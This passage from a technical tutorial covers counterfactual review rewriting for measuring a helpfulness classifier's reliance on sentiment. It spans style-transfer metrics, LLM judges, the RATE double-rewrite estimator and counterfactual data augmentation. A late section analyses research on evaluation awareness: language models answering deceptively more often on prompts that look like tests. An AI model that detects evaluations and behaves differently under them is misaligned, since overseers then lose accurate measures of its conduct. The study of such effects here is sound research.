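| He and colleagues | 35.3% | 60.2% | 80.1 |
| Hu and Li, without L_cf-z and L_cf-c | 75.0% | 67.8% | 36.3 |
| Hu and Li, full model | 77.0% | 61.4% | 42.3 |

The older systems have high overlap because they often copied the input. Adding the terms for z and c improved the new model's results in every column, so the terms evidently help, but they don't remove the correlation. Half of the test reviews already belong to the typical category for the requested sentiment, so a bias of 61.4% means that at least 23% of the other half switched category, assuming the category classifier is correct.

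This measure also describes the outputs only as a group, so a rewriter that gave every review a random category would score a perfect 50%. To check counterfactual pairs, the shop would have to compare each review's category before and after the rewrite, as the punctuation test did. The overlap of 42.3 suggests that much else changed too. On the standard unbiased Yelp data, the same model reached 91.9% accuracy with an overlap of 57.3, so the correlation seems to make the whole task harder, not just the part about category.

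The terms made a larger difference when the model wrote new reviews with a given sentiment instead of rewriting existing ones. They reduced the bias from 89.2%, about the same as in the training data, to 59.8%. A model that writes from scratch has no original text to guide what the review is about.

#### If the graph is wrong

The graph treats category as a cause of sentiment, or at least as a sign of one. This is reasonable because a product's category is fixed before anyone reviews it. But suppose c also includes whether the reviewer asked for a refund. Unhappy customers ask for refunds, so this is mostly a consequence of sentiment. L_cf-c would then train the rewriter to keep the refund, and the positive version might read "Wonderful boots. I sent them back for a refund." The same mistake would spoil balancing, since matching on refunds would leave an unusual set of happy customers who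 returned their boots. It would also spoil CATO if M included refunds.

Even with the right graph, the data may not determine how to divide a review between a and z, just as unpaired text alone may not determine the right rewriter. The category labels help keep category in z, but they don't help keep brand or price there unless those are closely tied to category.

### Which assumption can the shop defend?

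The shop has a category for every product and some positive reviews of shoes, so it should use those recorded categories first. It could match examples by product when prompting a language model, or weight the reviews when training a rewriter. It is also less common than it was in 2021 for only 2% of reviews to have a category label, because a language model can now label the rest cheaply. Labeling only helps with attributes that someone thinks to ask the model about.

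The data can't prove that the recorded context is sufficient but can provide evidence against it. Feder and colleagues suggest comparing generated texts with real ones that have the same context. If the shop makes negative boot reviews positive, the results should resemble real positive reviews of the same boots. A clear difference in length or price would suggest a missing attribute or a poor rewriter. A good match is weaker evidence, since a rewriter that swapped shoe sizes among the reviews would also produce one. The shop could also match on another attribute, such as price, and check whether this alters the helpfulness classifier's average change in score.

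Several collections per sentiment are more useful when some combinations are missing and can't be obtained, for example if a supplier provides only complaints. The shop should then choose collections whose category mixes differ as much as possible. Collections with 90%, 50% and 10% clothing among their positive reviews would show that category is unstable, but two collections of only electronics would not, however many reviews they hold.

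## Checking the generated pairs

The shop needs to know which rewritten reviews differ from their originals only in sentiment. Research on style transfer usually scores a rewrite on whether it has the requested attribute, keeps the content, and is fluent. Filtering by these scores removes many bad rewrites, but a rewrite can score well on all three and still change the shoe size mentioned in the review.

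### The usual scores and how to game them

For the first score, researchers count the outputs that an attribute classifier assigns to the requested value. They often train this classifier on the same collections as the rewriter. *MSSRNet* (2023) did so, and its classifier correctly labeled about 97% of real Yelp test sentences. A rewriter can get a perfect score by ignoring its input and always writing "I love this place". According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), researchers reported no other automatic score for the first neural systems.

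The most common score for content is BLEU, computed against the input or a human rewrite. BLEU calculates the proportion of the output's single words that also occur in the comparison text, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. It also penalises outputs that are too short. An exact copy of the input scores 100 when the input is the comparison text.

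Embedding similarity instead turns each text into a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so "two weeks" and "a fortnight" can count as close. But unrelated sentences can also score high. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) paired Amazon review sentences at random in *Style Transfer in Text* and found an average similarity of 0.863 out of 1, so a rewriter that scores 0.87 is barely above the average for random pairs.

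Fluency usually means perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the n words of a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

Lower perplexity is better, so a bland stock sentence scores well on this measure too. Krishna and colleagues point out that unnatural sentences made of common words also tend to have low perplexity. They used a classifier trained on human judgements of grammaticality instead.

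Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, showed that accuracy and BLEU are easy to manipulate together. They replaced each output that failed the sentiment classifier with a copy of another output from the same batch that passed and overlapped well with the input. Accuracy rose to 100%, and BLEU stayed within its normal variation. Retraining the same system from scratch could change accuracy by 5 points and BLEU by 8, so small differences between published systems mean little.

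### Agreement with human readers

*A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that 21 had no human evaluation. The papers used 35 different automatic scores for content, and researchers had validated only 15 of them.

*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) compared automatic scores with human ratings of three systems' rewrites of Yelp reviews. The correlation with the ratings was about 0.52 for the attribute classifier and about 0.42 for BLEU, where 1 would mean that a score rises exactly in line with the ratings and 0 that the two are unrelated. Perplexity had no significant correlation with the ratings.

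Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found similar weaknesses in rewrites by newer systems, including GPT-3.5. They also asked GPT-4 to act as a judge. These are the correlations for English sentiment transfer:

| Property | Usual score | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requested sentiment | Classifier: 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Content kept | BLEU with input: 0.24; embedding similarity: 0.54 | 0.42 |
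| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity: 0.13 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 was excellent at judging sentiment, but embedding similarity was better at judging content. Pauli and colleagues suspected that such results come from the test data. In older datasets, good rewrites happen to stay close to the original wording and bad ones don't, so any measure of closeness appears to work well.

They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites that breaks this link. For each original sentence, one rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content, while another stays closer to the wording but contains a deliberate error. In one case, a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil became a lunch with "the Brazilian first lady". On the sentiment examples, BLEU with the input had a correlation of −0.82 with human ratings of content, so it tended to score the rewrites with errors higher. Llama 3 70B, prompted as a judge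 and told which style change to expect, had a correlation of 0.80.

The negative figure is partly due to the design, and it is based on only 50 sentiment examples. But a rewriter that changes "size 9" to "size 8" makes exactly this kind of error, so the new test is more relevant to counterfactual pairs than the old ones.

Prompted judges aren't always the best way to check whether a rewrite keeps the original content. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, studied the removal of toxic language in nine languages. In six of the languages, a content score based on embeddings agreed with people better than the prompted judges did, although the judges were mostly better on toxicity. However, that score also used a human-written rewrite of each sentence, which the shop usually won't have.

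The most recent large comparison, *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026), tested 32 scores and judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on texts rewritten to match the style of a sample. The rewrites covered ten languages, and three people rated each one. GPT-5.5's agreement with people on which of two rewrites was more factually accurate was 0.88, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both did better (0.95 and 0.96) at spotting which rewrite had copied content from the style sample, an error the shop risks whenever it puts example reviews in a prompt.

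These figures cover only pairs that people rated clearly differently. When the judges scored every rewrite on its own, their correlations with human ratings of factual accuracy were only 0.45 and 0.48. For style, no score or judge had a correlation above 0.40. A judge is therefore a good way to choose between two candidate rewrites, but its score is much weaker evidence that the chosen one is free of errors.

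Jangra and de Wynter also argue that raw correlations undersell simple scores. They used human ratings to learn how each score relates to people's judgements in each language, then measured

Ψ = (MAE₀ − MAE_m) / (MAE₀ − MAE_H).

MAE_m is the average error when predicting human ratings from the score, MAE₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and MAE_H is the error of a single human rater. After this calibration, simple scores matched strong judges. On style, the best single score reached 0.43 and a combination of all the scores reached 0.78. This is encouraging, but the calibration took about 1,000 rated examples per language, each with two rewrites.

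Judges have their own biases. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists preferences for certain positions, for longer answers and for text from the judge's own model family, but still concludes that good judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) disputes this for software text. Studies often compare a judge with the pooled opinion of several people without checking how well one more person would have matched that opinion. When the researchers made this comparison on three benchmarks, the best judges matched the pooled opinion less well than the additional person did.

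### Why high scores are not enough

An attribute classifier trained on the shop's reviews can treat product words as signs of sentiment, as earlier examples showed. Suppose it adds up points for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. "Decent" is worth 1 point, "novel" 1.4 and "boots" −1.4. The classifier then rejects the correct counterfactual, "Decent boots", because it totals −0.4, and accepts "Decent novel", which wrongly changes the product, because it totals 2.4.

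Such a classifier might give a rewrite a high score even if it changes the topic. When a model trained by Fu and colleagues rewrote the title of a research paper on video enhancement as a news headline, it changed the topic by inserting "google smartphone", words typical of technology news.

Overlap scores have a different problem, because they don't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Here are two rewrites of the boot review:

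- "Wonderful boots. Wore them for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual size 8."
- "Wonderful boots. Wore them for a fortnight, mostly in wet weather, in my normal size 9."

The first output gets the size wrong but shares 14 of its 16 words with the original. The second output keeps every fact but shares only 10. BLEU can even penalise a harmless change more than a factual error. Ignoring punctuation, changing "mostly" in the middle of the review breaks four of its four-word sequences, while changing the "9" at the end breaks only one.

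Mir and colleagues proposed hiding style words before comparing content. This raised agreement among human raters from 0.17 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance. But the method finds style words by training a classifier on the two collections, so in the shop's data it could hide both "boots" and "novel" and conceal the change the shop needs to find.

### A checking procedure

The shop's specification lists what must stay fixed, so each item on that list needs a check.

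1. **Train a separate classifier for each fixed attribute that code can't test.** For both product category and sentiment, the shop can train on balanced reviews, as described earlier, so that neither attribute is a clue to the other. Neither classifier should have played any part in training the rewriter. Both should also be tried on unusual combinations, such as praise for boots, and on rewritten text. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that every kind of style score did worse in its test on machine-written text, with embedding scores falling by 38.3% and judges by 11.3%.
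2. **Use code where possible.** A short program can compare the sizes, numbers, brand names and lengths of the two versions. UNMASK checks its edits in this way. A mismatch isn't always an error, since "a fortnight" is two weeks, so a person or a judge should look at the flagged pairs.
3. **Have a judge look for other changes.** It should come from a different model family than the rewriter and list every factual difference, rather than give a mark out of five. Running it again with the two versions in the opposite order would reveal any position bias.
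4. **Report off-target changes separately for each direction.** A rewriter may turn boots into books when it adds praise but leave books alone when it adds complaints. Rewriting each text twice can cancel changes that happen in both directions, but not a change that happens in only one.
5. **Have people read a random sample blind.** Readers should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which is the original. They can then mark the sentiment of each, say which reads more naturally, and write down anything else that differs. Mir and colleagues found that raters agreed much more about which of two texts was more natural (0.53) than when they scored one text alone (0.17 to 0.31, depending on the cut-off).

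The sample that people review should include pairs that the automatic checks rejected, so that it also measures how often those checks are wrong. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because if reviewers find no errors in 50 pairs, the true error rate could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence).

### How many pairs pass everything?

Suppose the shop checks 200 pairs, 100 in each direction. The sentiment changes in 184 (92%), the category stays the same in 170 (85%), and 176 (88%) are fluent. These rates don't determine how many pairs pass all three checks.

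There are 16 failures on sentiment, 30 on category and 24 on fluency. If no pair fails twice, 70 pairs fail and only 130 pass. If the sentiment and fluency failures all fall among the 30 pairs that changed category, 170 pass. Multiplying the three rates gives about 138, but this assumes that the failures are independent, and a rewriter that loses track of a review may well fail in several ways at once. The shop has to count pair by pair. It might find this:

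| Check | Negative to positive | Positive to negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment changed | 94 | 90 | 184 |
| Category kept | 76 | 94 | 170 |
| Fluent | 87 | 89 | 176 |
| All three | 64 | 76 | 140 |

The joint count matters because only a pair with all three properties can isolate the effect of sentiment. In the table, adding praise changes the category four times as often as removing it does (24 cases against 6), a difference not visible in the overall figure of 85%.

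Krishna and colleagues showed that averaging each score separately can be misleading, using a system that does no rewriting. It copied 40% of the informal sentences and returned a random formal sentence for the rest. The copies kept the meaning and the random sentences had the right style, so the system's averages looked reasonable. The geometric mean of these averages was 58.9, slightly above the 58.7 and 58.5 of two real back-translation systems. When Krishna and colleagues instead multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, the fake system scored 7.3 and the real ones scored 20.0 and 18.6.

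Even the joint count depends on the accuracy of the checks. Suppose the human sample shows that the category classifier reports a change in 5% of pairs that kept their category and misses 10% of real changes. The 30 changes reported among the 200 pairs then correspond to about 24 real ones, since (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.118. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which pairs the classifier got wrong.

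### What discarding the failures does

Keeping the 140 good pairs and discarding the other 60 may leave a set that no longer represents the shop's reviews, even if each remaining pair is fine, because reviews that are harder to rewrite are more likely to be discarded.

Suppose half of the 200 originals are short reviews whose sentiment depends on one word, and half are long reviews full of specific complaints or praise. The filter keeps 90 short pairs and 50 long ones. If changing the sentiment moves the helpfulness score by 0.40 in short reviews and 0.10 in long ones, the average over all 200 originals is 0.25, but the average over the pairs kept is (90 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.10)/140 ≈ 0.29. The shop would overstate how much the classifier relies on sentiment, even though every pair it used was correct.

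A biased filter is more harmful. For example, the classifier that rejected "Decent boots" and accepted "Decent novel" would increase the proportion of category changes among the remaining pairs.

The shop can reduce the first problem by retrying failed rewrites before discarding them, as Gu and colleagues did. It can also weight the surviving pairs to restore the original mix of short and long reviews, which in this example brings the estimate back to 0.25. Weighting works only if the long reviews that survived resemble those that didn't. To test this, the shop could rewrite 20 of the failures by hand and see whether the classifier's score moves by a similar amount. If it doesn't, the estimate applies only to reviews the rewriter can handle.

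## Measuring a model's reliance on the signal

Once the shop has pairs it trusts, it can measure how far sentiment moves the helpfulness score. For one review, the effect is the difference between the scores of its positive and negative versions. The *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all reviews:

ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))].

R is the model's score, Y(1) is a review's positive version, and Y(0) is its negative version. The shop can also average over only the originally positive reviews (the effect on the treated, or ATT) or only the originally negative ones (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). The two averages can differ. For example, if sentiment affects the score more in book reviews, and most positive reviews are about books, the ATT will be larger than the ATU.

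Comparing the average scores of real positive and real negative reviews, without rewriting any of them, can give the wrong ATE. Suppose a classifier ignores sentiment and gives every book review 0.80 and every shoe review 0.50. If 80% of positive reviews are about books and 80% of negative ones are about shoes, the two averages are 0.74 and 0.56. They differ by 0.18, although the ATE is zero.

### Rewriting twice

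Rewrites avoid this problem but introduce another, because a rewriter usually changes more than the signal. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction that was developed for reward models but works for anything that gives a text a numerical score.

In their clearest example, the signal is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos, even when asked to change something else. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos.

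| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives a difference of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which is due to the typos rather than the vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both.

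Write Re(y, w) for the result of rewriting text y to have value w of the signal. For a text that starts with value 1, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and RATE replaces it with

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a text that starts with value 0, the single-rewrite estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y), and RATE uses

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging RATE's differences over the n₁ texts that have the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging over the n₀ texts that lack it estimates the ATU. The ATE is their weighted average, (n₁·ATT + n₀·ATU)/(n₁ + n₀).

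RATE's formulas don't use the original's score, but it is still useful to record. The gap between that score and the score of the rewrite of the rewrite (2.0 in the example) measures the effect of rewriting itself. Single-edit comparisons, including those behind UNMASK's confirmed patterns, can't separate this effect from the effect of the signal.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a text's attributes into the signal W, attributes Z that the rewriter never changes, and attributes ξ that it might change, such as spelling. They make two assumptions.

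1. **The errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** After any rewrite, the changeable attributes are a fresh draw ξ̃ from one distribution P_Re. It is the same whether the rewriter was adding the signal or removing it.
2. **The score is additive.** It splits into R(W, Z, ξ) = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the effect of spelling doesn't depend on sentiment or topic. (For a reward model, both parts may also depend on the prompt.)

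Their theorem covers independently sampled texts, a bounded score and data that contains both values of the signal. Under the two assumptions, RATE's estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are then unbiased and √n-consistent, meaning that the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof is short. For a text with W = 1, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

R₁(1, Z) + E[R₂(ξ̃₂)] − R₁(0, Z) − E[R₂(ξ̃₁)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z).

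The two R₂ terms cancel because ξ̃₁ and ξ̃₂ come from the same distribution. This leaves the true effect for the original text, because its own ξ would add the same amount to both versions.

The first assumption also requires that the draw not depend on the original ξ. If GPT-4o fixed only half the typos each time, a review with typos in 30% of its words would have them in 15% after the first rewrite and 7.5% after the second. The second rewrite would be cleaner than the first, which would push the ATT up and the ATU down. If the groups are the same size and start with similar numbers of typos, these errors cancel in the ATE but remain in the ATT and ATU.

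Additivity can fail too. Suppose praise adds 0.35 to the score of a tidy review and only 0.10 to one full of typos. RATE compares two tidy versions, so it gives 0.35 for both kinds of review. Reber and colleagues offer the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can, in some circumstances, give a correct answer. They don't claim that real rewriters and reward models satisfy its conditions exactly.

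The signal also has to make sense for every text. When GPT-4o had to add a sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse that sentiment, it wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

### What the experiments found

In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied how many words had typos. As the number rose, the plain difference and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while RATE stayed near zero.

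A second experiment measured the effect of length on DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify sentiment. Length should have little effect on such a model. About 9,000 film reviews were resampled so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. The plain difference closely followed this correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate barely changed.

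A third experiment used the reward model ArmoRM and a signal that should matter, the helpfulness of a response. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should not depend on which responses are in the test set. When the researchers made the helpful responses increasingly complex on average, the plain difference grew, while RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant.

They then applied RATE to three leading reward models without adding any correlation. Its estimated effects were much smaller than the plain difference for length, complexity and helpfulness, but larger for sentiment. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models was produced by trying to remove biases, including length bias, from another of the three. By RATE's estimate, this reduced length bias by less than the plain difference implies, and it may have made the model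 penalise complexity.

One example shows how this could happen. A short answer about shooter games began in lower case. Lengthening it raised ArmoRM's reward from 0.117 to 0.155, but shortening the longer version lowered the reward only to 0.147, so most of the gain probably came from tidier writing. Across the eight randomly chosen answers that Reber and colleagues print for this test, the single-rewrite estimate of the length effect averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate averages 0.002. Eight answers are too few to establish an effect size, but the single-rewrite estimate is positive in all eight, while the double-rewrite estimate is negative in three.

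Later work still finds that longer responses get higher rewards. *One Bias After Another* measures length bias in several reward models by rank correlation and reports values between 0.27 and 0.47. These results don't contradict RATE, because correlations across different responses also reflect everything else that long responses have in common. RATE measures the effect of the particular words GPT-4o adds or cuts, and another rewriter might pad differently, so it doesn't show that length never matters.

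### When the errors depend on direction

RATE gives wrong estimates when adding the signal has different side effects from removing it. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on sentiment but rises by 0.01 for every word. Positive rewrites are 20 words longer than the original review, and negative ones are 10 words shorter. RATE always compares a positive rewrite with a negative one, which differ by 30 words, so it estimates an effect of 0.30 when the true effect is zero.

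A single rewrite would be more accurate here. For originally positive reviews, it compares the original with a version 10 words shorter, giving 0.10. For originally negative reviews, it compares a version 20 words longer with the original, giving 0.20. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.15, half of RATE's error.

Reber and colleagues suggest testing for cancellation by changing the correlations in the evaluation data, as they did in their experiments, and checking that the estimate does not change. That test would miss this error, because the gap is 30 words regardless of the mix of reviews. The shop should instead compare the positive and negative rewrites on length, spelling, category and everything else in its specification. If they differ in length, it can request new rewrites that are within a few words of each other in length.

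The remaining errors must be small relative to the effect being measured. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses paired rewrites to calibrate language-model judges, gives a bound for the related problem of finding the directions in which scores respond to an irrelevant attribute. If the errors have size ρ and the intended signal has strength λ, the recovered directions are off by at most ρ/(λ − ρ), where 0 is perfect and 1 is a complete miss. The bound is about 0.11 when the errors are a tenth as large as the signal, and it reaches 1, where it is no longer informative, when they are half as large.

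### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

A model can also be unstable, changing its answer after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the first figure alone would be misleading evidence of gender bias.

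They therefore recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words, because paraphrases that change more of the text can flip more answers. For two medical triage questions, the share of answers that flipped rose from about 5% when paraphrases changed 5% of the text to about 13% when they changed 60%.

Yang and colleagues used this baseline to revisit a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and all five involved one model's response to colourful language. But the tests used just 100 patient descriptions, so they could easily have missed small effects. Paraphrases can also shift the meaning slightly, which means an effect must be larger to exceed the baseline.

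The method can detect real effects. In 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied so widely between biographies (standard deviation 15 to 20), and the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline.

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so instability always raises it. Random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel in an average effect, so there instability mainly widens the margin of error. The shop could use RATE to estimate the average effect of sentiment, and a matched paraphrase to judge whether individual scores move more than they would after any edit.

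### Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate

Some signals, such as whether a prompt looks like a test, are harder to isolate than sentiment. Researchers want to know whether language models behave differently in response to this signal, an ability they call evaluation awareness. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure this by rewriting test-like prompts to look like everyday use.

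They started with 371 role-play prompts, each of which gives the model a character and a situation that tempts the character to lie. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Probe.** A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scores how much each prompt resembles everyday use. It reads layer 23 of Llama 3.3 70B.
2. **Rewrite.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes seven everyday versions of the prompt, and the one with the highest probe score goes forward. If none beats the original, the original stays.
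3. **Evaluate.** Six models answer both prompts. Judge models label each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal by comparing it with an honest and a deceptive example.

The average probe score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of prompts above the probe's threshold for everyday use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Randomly perturbing the sentences left that share at 15.1%. The models' behaviour changed much more:

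| Model | Honest, before → after | Deceptive, before → after | Refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

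On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The models were less deceptive on the everyday prompts, which is evidence against Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark scores are "optimistic upper bounds" on behaviour in real use.

#### Did only the realism change?

The rewriting instructions alone make this doubtful, because Claude had to shorten each prompt, remove labels and lists, and merge everything into one conversational paragraph. The average prompt shrank only slightly, from 96 tokens to 90, but the format changed completely.

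The task changed as well. In one original, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline, and the manager asks why. The model answered in character, blaming technical problems, and the judges labelled this deceptive. In the rewrite, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager. The model recommended owning up, and the judges labelled this honest. It is much easier to be honest when advising a real person than when playing a liar, so a model could produce the same result without detecting whether it was in a test.

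Some rewrites also changed the facts. Another original describes an employee who wants to spread "false rumors" about a colleague. The rewrite is a question about how to "subtly reinforce negative perceptions" of the colleague's work, and it leaves out that the rumours are false. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand for matching intent, so they evidently allowed changes that a stricter specification would forbid.

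Choosing the best of seven rewrites by probe score may make this worse, because it favours whatever the probe responds to. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained similar probes on a smaller Llama model and tested them on ordinary users' prompts that had been rewritten as multiple-choice or structured maths questions. The probes classified 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the layout seems to have caused the misclassifications.

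When Devbunova trained a probe on data in which format and context were unrelated, the error fell to 7.2%. That probe might partly have learned to recognise the datasets, because it was evaluated on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. Xiong and colleagues used a different probe, so the 94.5% figure doesn't apply directly to it. But their probe also learned from a contrast between test and everyday prompts, so it could have the same weakness.

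The control with random perturbations shows that careless edits don't raise the probe score, but it doesn't separate realism from format or task either. A better design would include role-play and advice versions of each situation, each in both a test-like and an everyday style. Rewriting twice wouldn't be enough, because turning an advice question back into a role-play reverses the task and the format along with the realism. RATE can't remove these errors because they depend on the direction of the rewrite.

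### Comparing with counterfactuals written by people

None of these methods shows how close an estimate comes to the truth on ordinary text, where the true effect is unknown. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) built a reference from human edits. Crowdworkers took 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping the rest. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might be edited to make the waiter friendly. Five people rated each of the dataset's 15,089 texts, including the edits, from one to five stars, and 99% of the edits changed the aspect as intended.

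These pairs give both the effect of each aspect on human ratings and its effect on a model's predictions. Here are the average changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, with BERT as the model:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT matches people closely on food and noise but gives service about 45% too much weight and ambiance about 37% too much.

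Abraham and colleagues also used the pairs to grade methods that estimate such effects without human edits. A simple method did best or tied for best. It finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses that review as the counterfactual.

Language models later did much better. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a text and hold the confounding ones fixed. They measured error as the distance between the effects estimated from these edits and those estimated from human edits. ChatGPT's error was 0.30 with a few examples in the prompt and 0.32 with none. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and choosing a random review with the right value of the aspect gave 0.66. A small model trained on human-written pairs did best, at 0.28.

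Averaging over ten counterfactuals per review lowered that model's error to 0.24 and ChatGPT's to 0.28. Averaging removes random variation between rewrites, but not changes common to all of them, such as corrected typos.

*LIBERTy*, a 2026 successor by Toker, Calderon and colleagues, reversed the ranking. It replaced human edits with a simulated world in which the causal model is known. The researchers drew values for attributes such as gender, education and work experience, and GPT-4o wrote a text from them, following a persona and template. To produce a counterfactual, they changed one attribute, updated everything it affects, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. Measured against these counterfactuals, prompted rewriting had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method.

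Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate how people edit short reviews, which isn't the same as following the process that produced the text. That is plausible, but in their own reference, GPT-4o writes about 300 words from scratch each time, so changing one attribute may also alter wording that an editor would have left alone. The measured effect then includes the tested model's response to that new wording.

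The two references also measure different effects. In the simulated job applications, gender affects a candidate's quality only through attributes such as education and work experience, so a counterfactual applicant may have a different career. Comparing the two applicants therefore measures the total effect of gender. An employer who wants to know whether a screening model treats people with identical careers differently by gender needs the direct effect, which requires a rewrite that keeps the career fixed. The shop also needs the direct effect, because its specification holds the product, the sizing advice and the amount of detail constant. Careful human edits are therefore the closer standard for its rewrites.

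## Training a model on the generated pairs

If praise raises the helpfulness score, the shop can add its pairs to the training data and retrain the classifier. This is called counterfactual data augmentation, and it can use two kinds of edit. A label-flipping edit might remove the details from a helpful boot review but keep it just as positive, and the new text is labeled unhelpful. A label-preserving edit makes the review negative, and the new text is still labeled helpful.

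The shop needs edits that keep the label the same, like those CATO used for hospital notes. Most experiments have used edits that change the label, so their results apply only partly to the shop.

### What each edit does to a linear classifier

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show how label-flipping edits work in the model of stable and unstable features that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. The label y is again 1 or −1, x_r stands for the stable ("robust") features and x_s for the unstable ("spurious") ones, and all variances are 1:

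x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, I),  x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, I).

For the shop, let y be 1 for a helpful review, x_r the amount of detail and x_s the amount of praise, with both means equal to 1. A least-squares fit has weights w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), which gives detail and praise a weight of 1/3 each. The fit can't distinguish detail from praise because both have the same relation to the label.

A label-flipping edit reverses the label and moves detail by −2y, to the average of the other class. It leaves praise unchanged, so each value of praise now occurs once with each label. Praise is no longer correlated with the label or with detail, and the weights become 1/2 for detail and 0 for praise.

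Joshi and He's model covers only label-flipping edits, but the same algebra applies to label-preserving ones. Moving the praise by −2y while keeping the label also removes both correlations and again gives weights of 1/2 and 0.

The two recipes differ when an edit leaves something out. Suppose there are two robust features, detail and sizing advice, and two spurious ones, praise and being about a book. These are the weights if all four are equally informative in the original data:

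| Training data | Detail | Sizing advice | Praise | About a book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Label-flipping edits to detail and advice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-flipping edits to detail only | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-preserving edits to praise only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

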